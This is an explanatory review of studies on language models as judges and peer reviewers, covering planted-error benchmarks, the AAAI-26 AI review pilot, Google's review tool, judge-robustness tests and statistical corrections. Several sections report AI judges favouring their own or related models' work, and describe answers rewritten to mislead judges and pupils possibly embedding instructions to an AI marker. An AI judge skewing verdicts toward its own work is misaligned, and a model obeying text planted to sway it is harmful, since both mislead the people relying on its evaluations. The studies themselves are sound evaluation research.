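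The match between 71.6% here and 71 in the psychology papers is largely a coincidence, although Litvak calls the two sets of results very similar. The errors were different, and GPT-5.5 reached 71 with high reasoning and no special program, whereas Nguyen and colleagues switched its reasoning off. Reviewer3 also scored similarly on both, with 26.5% here and 30% in the psychology papers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Reviewer3 deliberately makes only a few high-priority comments, so a low recall doesn't necessarily make it a poor reviewer.

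In 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave every paper in full review an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the conference's system on 120 papers from the previous year's conference, in which a model had planted 783 flaws, one at a time. The system has GPT-5 assess different aspects of a paper in separate stages, then draft, criticise and revise a review. It caught 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt.

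Two people also checked a sample of 35 flaws and agreed that a reviewer ought to raise 22 of them.

| Aspect of the paper | Single prompt | Full system | Flaws worth raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and contribution) | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |

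If only 22 of every 35 planted flaws are worth raising, an ideal reviewer that ignored the rest would score 63%, about the same as the system's 63.9%. The sample is small, so the true share worth raising could be anywhere from about 47% to 79%. Still, the system did worst on presentation and significance, the two aspects with the fewest worthwhile flaws, so some of the flaws it missed were probably not worth raising. It also dropped some real findings. The stage devoted to significance caught 53.2% of significance flaws, but only 44.8% appeared in the final review.

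The same problem affects the other tests to a lesser degree. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the errors in their test and found that 33 were valid, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. Six models together caught 83.3% of the errors in the test. They would have caught over 99% if their misses had been independent, but some of the supposed errors that all six missed may not have been real.

Both teams scored the catches more carefully than Litvak did. Nguyen and colleagues counted a catch only if the comment quoted the altered passage and a model then judged that the comment's explanation matched the planted error. Biswas and colleagues had two people check 40 of their scoring model's decisions, and both agreed with all but one, so the scoring model probably didn't distort their results much.

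Neither benchmark measures false alarms, but Nguyen and colleagues offer two indirect clues. They ran OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 on conference papers judged weak or strong by their citations, awards and review scores. It made an average of 22 comments on the weak papers and 16 on the strong ones. When a weak paper was paired with a strong one, the weak paper received more comments about 83% of the time. The comments evidently aren't random, though the model may have recognised some of the most cited papers.

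The second clue comes from a public website where authors can use OpenAIReview with Claude Opus 4.6. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model classified the disliked comments by probable fault, labelling 109 as false alarms, 49 as trivial, 43 as unreasonable requests for detail and 63 as correct but unwelcome. These votes can't give a false-alarm rate, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and authors aren't neutral judges of criticism of their own work.

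### Measuring precision and recall on the same papers

A good model finds about 70% of the errors in one kind of review, and about 60% of its criticisms are useful in another, much shorter kind. Finding the 71 errors in the psychology papers took 51 comments per paper, while the 60% comes from reviews with at most five criticisms. A model that made five comments on a paper with ten planted errors could normally catch no more than half of them. If it made 51, its precision would probably be well below 60%, since it would have to include many less important points.

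To measure both precision and recall, a study would have experts rate the same reviews that it searches for planted errors. It should also set the length of the reviews, or have each reviewer rank its comments so that the researchers can calculate both measures for the top 5, 10 and 20. That would show whether a system with high recall is better at finding errors or only makes more comments.

Two specialists in the field should confirm beforehand that each planted error is real and worth raising. The systems would also have to review the original papers, because a system that makes the same comment on both versions hasn't detected the planted error. Some papers should contain natural errors that the authors later corrected, to test whether planted errors are unusually easy or hard to find.

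None of the three planted-error studies measured how many of the errors human reviewers would catch, so we don't know whether 71 out of 100 is better or worse than a typical psychologist would do.

The raters shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote a comment, so all comments should have the same format. Two experts should rate each comment and a third should settle disagreements, because a single expert's verdict that a criticism is wrong is unreliable.

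This would be feasible but would take many hours. In the *Nature* study, each rating took about seven minutes on average, including the time to read the paper. At that rate, rating GPT-5.5's 512 comments on the psychology papers twice would take about 125 hours. Rating a random sample of 200 comments twice would take about 50 hours and would estimate GPT-5.5's precision to within roughly 7 percentage points.

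## Experiments that change the input and leave its quality alone

Besides planting errors, which a good reviewer should notice, researchers can make changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines to an essay, rewording it or telling the judge that somebody else wrote it. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, so researchers can detect a mistake without asking an expert which verdict was right.

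The models gave longer university essays higher marks, but so did the human markers, so length may partly reflect quality. Researchers can test the effect of length alone by padding an essay without adding anything new. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. Two of their three judges wrongly preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4, the third, did so 8.7% of the time.

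Researchers still have to check that the edit doesn't change the quality of the work, and some verdicts would have changed without the edit. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts when it marks the same essays again, and 10% after someone re-indents them, the indentation explains only about 2 of the 10 percentage points.

A judge that gives every essay the same mark would pass all of these tests, so researchers also make edits that change quality, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims.

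### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

In early 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published free software that runs both kinds of test on any judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The tests used three collections of texts: FORTRESS (threats to public safety), HarmBench (harmful content) and PERSUADE (school essays marked from 1 to 6). The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict, averaged over the four models.

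| Version of the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Reworded | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | – | 48% |
| Rewritten so that the verdict should reverse | 50% | 63% | – |

These scores mix stability with accuracy because they measure each verdict's agreement with the expected label, not with the judge's own verdict on the original. The judges gave the expected mark to only 38% of the unchanged school essays, so their low scores on the reformatted ones don't show that formatting confused them. Sonnet 4.5's marks for the unchanged essays correlated with the expected marks at 0.94 but differed from them by 0.9 on average, so it was apparently marking consistently on a different scale.

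Dev and colleagues conclude that changing the layout lowers judges' scores more than changing the wording. Compared with the unchanged copies, that is true on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS rewording lowered scores by 26 points and layout changes by at most 11. Each test had only 10 to 16 items, so a judge that scored 60% on ten items could have a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Llama 4 Maverick gave the expected verdict on 38% of the unchanged HarmBench copies and 93% of those with extra spaces, though the spaces are very unlikely to have made it a better judge.

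The software also edits logs of AI agents to add or remove a violation of the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 of 16 added violations and correctly judged 15 of 16 repaired logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but judged only 12 repaired logs correctly. People had to correct 14 of the 16 logs with added violations before using them in the test.

Dev and colleagues found no judge that was reliable throughout. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, did best on average on two of the three text collections and tied for best on the agent logs, but it scored as low as 30% on individual tests. The samples are too small to rank the four judges. The tool is more useful than this first trial, because anyone can use it to test their own judge on more items.

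### JudgeBiasBench

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests edits designed to mislead on a larger scale. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, has 4,504 cases covering 12 biases. Each case starts with two answers and a human verdict on which is better. For most of the biases, a model rewrites the worse answer, for example to sound more confident or to cite an authority, and removes the same feature from the better one. In other cases the answers stay the same, but the judge is told that most people prefer the worse one, or sees the two in swapped order.

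A rewrite could accidentally make the worse answer better, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and dropped cases where its verdict no longer matched the human one. This makes the labels more reliable but probably understates the bias, because it also removes cases in which the rewrite led Gemini to the wrong verdict.

The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Some verdicts would change on a second run even without the edit, so the table also gives the net fall in accuracy, calculated from the published counts of verdicts that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

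| Judge | Correct verdicts lost | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8% | 444 | 222 | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 4.5 points |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | 2.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |

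No judge lost more than half its correct verdicts overall, but some did on individual biases. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 66.0% on length and 52.8% on position, and several judges with special training lost more than half on other biases. Among the stronger off-the-shelf models, o4-mini lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was made longer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 22.1% when the worse answer had more attractive formatting.

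The tests for racial and gender bias are harder to interpret. They add a phrase such as "I am black" to the start of the better answer, and o4-mini then got wrong 25.5% of the verdicts it had previously got right. But the phrase has nothing to do with the question, so a judge may mark the answer down as it would for any irrelevant phrase.

### Cases chosen because a judge got them wrong

Error rates above 50% come from a different benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, described in *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) and built from the 620 pairs in JudgeBench. The researchers first automated the search for biases. One model rewrote wrong answers to exploit known biases, and a weaker judge explained its mistaken verdicts. The first model then searched those explanations for new biases, such as a preference for unusual information.

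The researchers then rewrote each wrong answer in ten ways, which gave 6,200 cases. They kept only the 1,341 in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, picked the wrong answer whichever answer came first. People checked these and removed 163 in which the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178. Four of the five models tested on these cases did no better than guessing, including GPT-4o, which was wrong 74.7% of the time. The fifth, Doubao-Seed-1.6 from the Chinese company ByteDance, was wrong 20.4% of the time.

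These figures mostly measure how often other models share Qwen's mistakes. The 1,341 cases are the ones Qwen failed, about 22% of the 6,200, so it would score 0% on them. If GPT-4o had made no errors on the discarded cases, its error rate on all 6,200 would be about 14%. The true rate is certainly higher, but the selected cases aren't enough to calculate it.

Lai and colleagues also report results without this selection for seven small open models. On average, the rewriting raised their error rate on JudgeBench from about 42% to 49%.

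Longer answers may explain much of the effect. In a separate check on RewardBench, rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewritten answers back to their original length reduced it to 27.9%. Cutting an answer short may also make it look worse, so length may not account for the whole drop. Still, the drop is evidence against the paper's conclusion that length is not the main cause.

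### Pairs with no real difference

The simplest test of this kind shows the judge the same answer twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines dark current as any preference between the two copies when the judge could have declared a tie. The term is borrowed from light sensors, where it means the faint signal a sensor gives in complete darkness.

They found very little of it. Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.6 35B declared a tie on all 102 duplicates from RewardBench 2, and GPT-oss 120B picked a winner on 2 of them under one of two prompts. (Even 0 out of 102 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.)

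A model can easily detect that two texts are identical, so the researchers also used 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner every time, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position again when the answers were swapped. Qwen 2.5 14B picked a winner in 99% of its verdicts and Qwen 2.5 32B in 26%. Some of these preferences might be reasonable, because nobody had confirmed that the answers were equally good.

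Computer programs allow a stricter test. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of different-looking programs and checked that both programs in each pair gave the right result on every permitted input. Three newer open models declared a tie on every pair, regardless of which program came first. Qwen 3.8 also preferred a correct program to a faulty one about 95% of the time, and GPT-oss 120B always did. However, the programs were simple, and the prompt told the models to ignore style and length.

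Making a judge more cautious can reduce its correct choices as well as its wrong ones. With a prompt that allowed a winner only if it had a material advantage, Qwen 2.5 32B made 16 wrong choices in 204 comparisons instead of 35, but its correct choices also fell from 168 to 120 because it declared far more ties. On Qwen 3.6, wrong choices rose from 23 to 28 with the stricter prompt.

### Whether models favour their own work

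Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, higher than the quality of the output justifies. A model that usually picks its own answers may write better ones, so researchers have to separate self-preference from real differences in quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The measure is

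β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it picks a given answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Own answer chosen (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Self-preference (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
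| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. But seven of the 20 picked the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the gap in quality was large. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. Self-preference is evidently not universal, and better judges didn't consistently show less of it.

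The method's baseline can't fully remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Every pair in the baseline appears with each answer as the target, so ρ₀ is half the rate at which the judge gives a firm verdict, whichever answers it prefers. A judge that favors bullet points and also writes in them would still get a high β.

This result also depends on the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini, which correlated with each other at only 0.66. If both models overrate Claude's answers, the answers from other models that they score as equally good are actually better, and Claude would seem to underrate its own answers even when its ratings are accurate. In 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method on whether two answers were equally good.

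### Changing the judge instead of the answer

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers do better with a related judge than with unrelated ones, using four families of older open models. The related judge was always a different model from the same family, so no judge saw its own answers.

Comparing the scores a judge gives its own family with those it gives other families is a misleading test of bias. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased (+16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), but these differences almost exactly followed the quality of each family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, while the others gave them 54.4%. The advantage of having a related judge was therefore 7.6 points for both families, compared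 with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

One possible cause is familiarity, since a model finds text from its own family easier to predict. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity causes it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for HealthBench.

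Newer judges also favour their own or related models, though not in every test. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more often a judge preferred a related model than human raters did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The excess was 7.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4 judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.3 points for GPT-5 judging GPT-4o mini. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, also found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards related models. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did not favour its own planned tool calls overall, but it did overrate the order of those calls by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

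In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored the same AI agents out of 7. Opus gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for agents based on Claude than for the others. With only two judges, this could mean that Opus scores Claude-based agents too high or that GPT-5.5 scores them too low. The two judges' rankings of the agents still correlated at 0.92.

### The effect of an author's name

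Judges may also react to information in the prompt about who wrote the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, the researchers had each model choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the judges scored these selections out of 7.

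Without labels, GPT-5.5 marked its own selections 0.86 higher than the others, and Opus 4.7 marked its own 0.51 higher. But other judges also gave high marks to the selections of the models that seemed most biased. After the researchers adjusted for this and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average self-preference was 0.003.

They then told the judge that a selection was either its own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The judge's own selections averaged 4.92 when labelled as its own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48 with the same labels. The label changed the mark by about 0.4, and the true author made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the family effect that Awuni and colleagues found, because a list of story elements contains no familiar prose. The label's effect is a good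 reason to remove authors' names before a model marks anything.

### Which figure matters for which use

The measured biases range from almost nothing to an error rate of 75%, mainly because the studies chose their cases differently. On ordinary MT-Bench answers, Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in the best judges and almost no length bias in any judge. JudgeBiasBench deliberately makes the worse answer more attractive, and JudgeBench-Pro keeps only the attempts that worked on another model.

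Anyone estimating the average quality of a large batch of ordinary work needs the figures for ordinary cases. Most pairs of answers in such a batch differ clearly in quality, so a slight bias toward long answers rarely decides the verdict. But a bias that affects all of one model's answers doesn't average out, however large the batch. The 6.7-point average advantage that Awuni and colleagues found is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. A ranking that close needs judges from several model families, or judges unrelated to the models being ranked.

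For a single decision between two similar pieces of work, the results on difficult cases are more relevant, because irrelevant features affect the verdict most when the pieces are close in quality. The user can reverse the order, reformat both pieces and ask again, then send the case to a person if the verdict changes.

The selected cases in JudgeBench-Pro matter most when writers gain from a high mark and can try many versions, or when a program generates hundreds of answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Text written to sway a judge can succeed, and both situations amount to a search for the judge's mistakes, so its average error rate on ordinary work understates how often it will be wrong in them.

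## Evaluation by models in live use

Most of the studies above tested judges on work collected for the purpose, where a wrong verdict harmed nobody. Since 2025, conferences, schools and AI companies have also used models for evaluations with real consequences. These cases show what evaluation costs at scale and how people respond to it, but rarely how often the model is right, because nobody has an answer key. In each case, the people who ran the system also reported the results.

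### The AAAI-26 review pilot

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to review them. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review also received one clearly labelled AI review. The system wrote all the AI reviews in under 24 hours for less than a dollar per paper, and OpenAI donated the use of its models.

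The AI review supplemented at least two human reviews and contained no score or recommendation. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers to reject early, and authors whose papers were still under review could reply to it before the final decision.

Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, divided the review into steps so that GPT-5 would check each aspect of a paper more deeply. Earlier studies had found that simply giving a model the paper and asking for a review produces poor ones. The system first converts the PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, which the model had misread in early trials. Five prompts then cover, in turn, the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and each prompt includes the results of the earlier ones. The model can run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web to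 assess significance. It then drafts the review, checks the draft against the paper for mistakes and unsupported claims, and revises it. This procedure beat a single prompt in the planted-flaw test.

A second model, o4-mini, looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to an author's identity, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The model didn't have the papers, so it couldn't detect false criticisms of them. The team separately checked the 1,356 citations in 100 reviews. A detection service flagged ten, and only one of those was wrong, naming a real paper but the wrong venue.

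### What the AAAI survey measured

The organisers attached a questionnaire to every review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows eight of the nine, and positive numbers favour the AI reviews.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human ones |
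|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggestions for the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggestions for the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overstressing minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the review had changed their view of the paper.

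The differences in the table are hard to interpret because they pool all respondents, and the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If committee members rated every review one point higher than authors did, the AI reviews would score 0.37 points higher without being any better. If authors were the more generous group, the pooled figures would understate the AI reviews' advantage. The mix of respondents can't explain the whole result, though, because authors on their own also preferred the AI reviews, and more strongly than committee members did.

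Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a voluntary survey, but it isn't obvious whether enthusiasts or objectors responded more often. Most respondents (57.8%) said they had expected AI reviews to be useful, but they answered that question after the reviews had come out.

Respondents also knew which review came from AI. Some may have rated it generously because they had expected little, since 55.6% said it showed capabilities beyond what they had expected from AI. Others objected to AI reviewing on principle and may have rated it harshly. Authors also had reason to prefer the AI review because it didn't include a score that could get their paper rejected. Authors rejected in the first phase received the questionnaire along with the rejection. Resentment can't be the only reason for the preference,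 however, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Even a blind survey with a perfect response rate would measure people's opinions of the reviews, which may not match the reviews' accuracy. A committee member who hasn't worked through a proof may accept a false but confidently worded objection to it. Still, the AAAI respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than the human ones, which fits the expert ratings in Kim and colleagues' *Nature* study.

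The AAAI respondents' complaint about minor issues doesn't fit that study, where the models did better than people on significance. But those models could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas the AAAI respondents complained that the reviews were too long. Limiting review length might therefore fix much of this problem.

It would not fix the most frequent complaint in the written comments, which was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Those poor judgments may be partly because GPT-5's knowledge ended in September 2024, about a year before the conference. It was also instructed to disregard papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, and much AI research circulates as preprints long before peer review.

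Every paper received an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show whether the reviews led to better decisions. A changed opinion in 13.8% of responses is not negligible at a conference this large, but nobody knows how many of those changes were improvements. A conference could learn more by giving AI reviews to a random half of the papers and having experts check the decisions on both halves.

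### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Authors can usually check a criticism of their own paper more easily than a committee member can, and they lose little by ignoring a bad one. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) only to authors, who could use it once before the submission deadline. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes trials at two computer science conferences, STOC in November 2025 and ICML in January 2026. The tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions.

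PAT also divides the work, but by parts of the paper rather than by type of fault. One model splits the paper into themes and gives more computing time to the harder parts. Other models examine each part in depth, with access to the whole paper. A final model merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented papers and theorems.

Google's researchers considered running one model many times, but this would give authors too much to check. If each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, ten runs would produce about 100 items for every critical error found. Separate runs may also concentrate on the same pages and neglect the rest.

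The trials used what Google calls an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so they are only indirect evidence about off-the-shelf models. The table shows some of the authors' answers to Google's survey.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback was mostly or all factually grounded | 55.8% | 64.8% |
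| PAT found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the review | – | 31% |

More than 90% of respondents found the feedback helpful, but far fewer thought that most of it was factually sound. High approval from authors is a poor guide to whether a tool is accurate enough to help decide which papers to accept. An author who receives ten comments, five of them false, may still be happy if one of the others saves the paper, but the same review would be much less useful to an editor who can't easily tell which five are false.

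The reports of serious errors are better evidence, because the authors had to understand each error well enough to repair it. One author said PAT found a bug that the team had missed for months, and that fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages. But the survey covers at most 18% of the submissions, and authors had more reason to reply if PAT had caught a serious error in their paper.

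Jayaram and colleagues suggest that serious errors were more common at ICML because its papers are less mathematically rigorous. That is plausible, but they had also extended the tool between the two trials, so the two rates come from different versions of it. Authors at both conferences reported that PAT sometimes marked correct arguments as wrong, a fault that Google is still trying to reduce.

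Google also tested PAT on 26 published papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The errors were the authors' own mistakes, not planted ones. Running on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, PAT found 26 of them, while a single prompt to the same model found 16. This large gap supports dividing the work, as AAAI's test did. Both figures may be too high because the errors were already public, so the model could have seen some of them in training or through its web searches. The figures also measure only recall, not how many false alarms PAT raised.

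### School writing judged in pairs

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, first tried having a model mark each script directly. As it explains in *Can you find the AI howler?*, it now shows the model two scripts at a time, asks which is better, and combines thousands of these judgements into a single scale. People then compare some of the same scripts to check the scale.

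The usual statistical method for building such a scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives scripts A and B the values a and b that best fit all the verdicts, assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A script one unit above another should win about 73% of their comparisons. The method doesn't need to compare every pair. No More Marking assigns 90% of the comparisons to AI and 10% to people, so that people see every script twice. Each script therefore appears in about 20 comparisons. For 100 scripts, that makes 1,000 comparisons out of a possible 4,950.

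No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the company has assessed nearly 200,000 pieces of writing with AI, and that human error caused all the very large disagreements between people and the AI. The company thought the AI was wrong in a few smaller disagreements.

This is weaker evidence for the AI than it sounds, even if the company, which decided who was at fault, was right every time. A human verdict is a single decision, so one careless choice can produce a large disagreement. A script's place on the scale depends on about 18 AI comparisons, so one careless choice by the model mostly averages out. The biggest disagreements would therefore tend to be human errors even if the model were no better than a person at a single comparison. Disagreements also can't reveal a bias that people and the model share, such as favoring longer essays.

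The human comparisons offer some protection against cheating. When a reader worried that pupils might write instructions to the AI in their essays, the company replied that the people who see each script can report any such instructions. A person would easily notice an open instruction to give full marks, but could miss phrases a pupil chose because the model tends to favour them.

*Principles of AI use in marking*, from England's exam regulator Ofqual, confirms that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark in a regulated qualification breaks Ofqual's rules.

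### Anthropic's ratings of its own research

Anthropic has used its models to judge how much of the company's research they do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index of how far Claude has automated the company's AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3 the AI collaborates with people, and at level 4 it leads, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

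According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge then assigned the level. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

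The 26% figure depends heavily on how the judge separates collaborating (level 3) from leading (level 4), because most of the work is at level 3. If the judge wrongly rated one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, the true share would be about 19%. The February figure is some evidence against an error that large, if the same judge produced it and many tasks had already reached level 3 by then.

A separate judge grades each task, so the model that investigated it does not. But both are Claude models, so they may share the same idea of what counts as leading, and the judge relies on evidence the other model gathered. Studies of self-preference disagree about Claude models, so they don't clearly show which way this would shift the ratings.

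Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. According to a Korean summary of the post, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), outsiders would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model to verify the index. Neither the separate judge nor these plans provide an error rate. To estimate one, researchers who know the work could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Having two people rate each task would show how often people agree about the levels.

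Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish everything they find. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to METR, much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right interpretation.

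## Statistical limits and corrections for an imperfect evaluator

If somebody measured how often Anthropic's judge was wrong, they could correct its 26% figure. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, because the share of people who test positive isn't the share who are ill. Their correction requires a sample of cases with reliable labels.

### Working back from the observed rate

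The correction uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it recognises, the same quantity as recall. Specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. The judge's positive verdicts are a mixture of real cases it recognised and other cases it wrongly accepted:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

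true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kim and colleagues applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two criticisms of a paper made the same point. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 matching pairs (87.1%) and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs (96.8%). If it labels 5% of pairs as matching, the corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.839, or about 2.1%. If it labels 30% as matching, the corrected rate is about 31.9%. Like DeepSeek-V3 with the university-level proofs, GPT-5.4 overstates low rates and understates high ones. Its two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 20%.

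In the study, GPT-5.4 judged that 20.7% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with 6.0% of those from two humans. The correction changed these figures to 20.9% and 3.4%, raising the ratio between them from about 3.5 to about 6. But the corrected human figure depends heavily on three false alarms among the 94 non-matching pairs. It would have been 5.7% with one false alarm and 0.8% with five. Its published 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.7%.

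### Why single verdicts stay wrong

If GPT-5.4 reports matches in 500 of 10,000 pairs, its measured error rates imply that about 187 of those are real, 313 are false alarms, and it has missed another 28. The corrected total of about 215 is right, but the formula can't identify which of the reported matches are false alarms, and nearly two thirds of them are. Similarly, a school could use a corrected total to estimate how many essays deserve a fail, but not to decide which students have failed.

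### How many labels a correction needs

If a judge's error rates are uncertain, the corrected total is uncertain too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's estimates of how often recommended titles were missing from a catalogue. One data set had only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were impossible because they were below zero.

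*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the confidence interval around a corrected pass rate. In its example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity passes 30% of the answers, and about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. This case is unusually easy because a judge with 70% specificity would pass 30% of the answers even if all of them were wrong. The corrected pass rate is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because a rate can't be negative.

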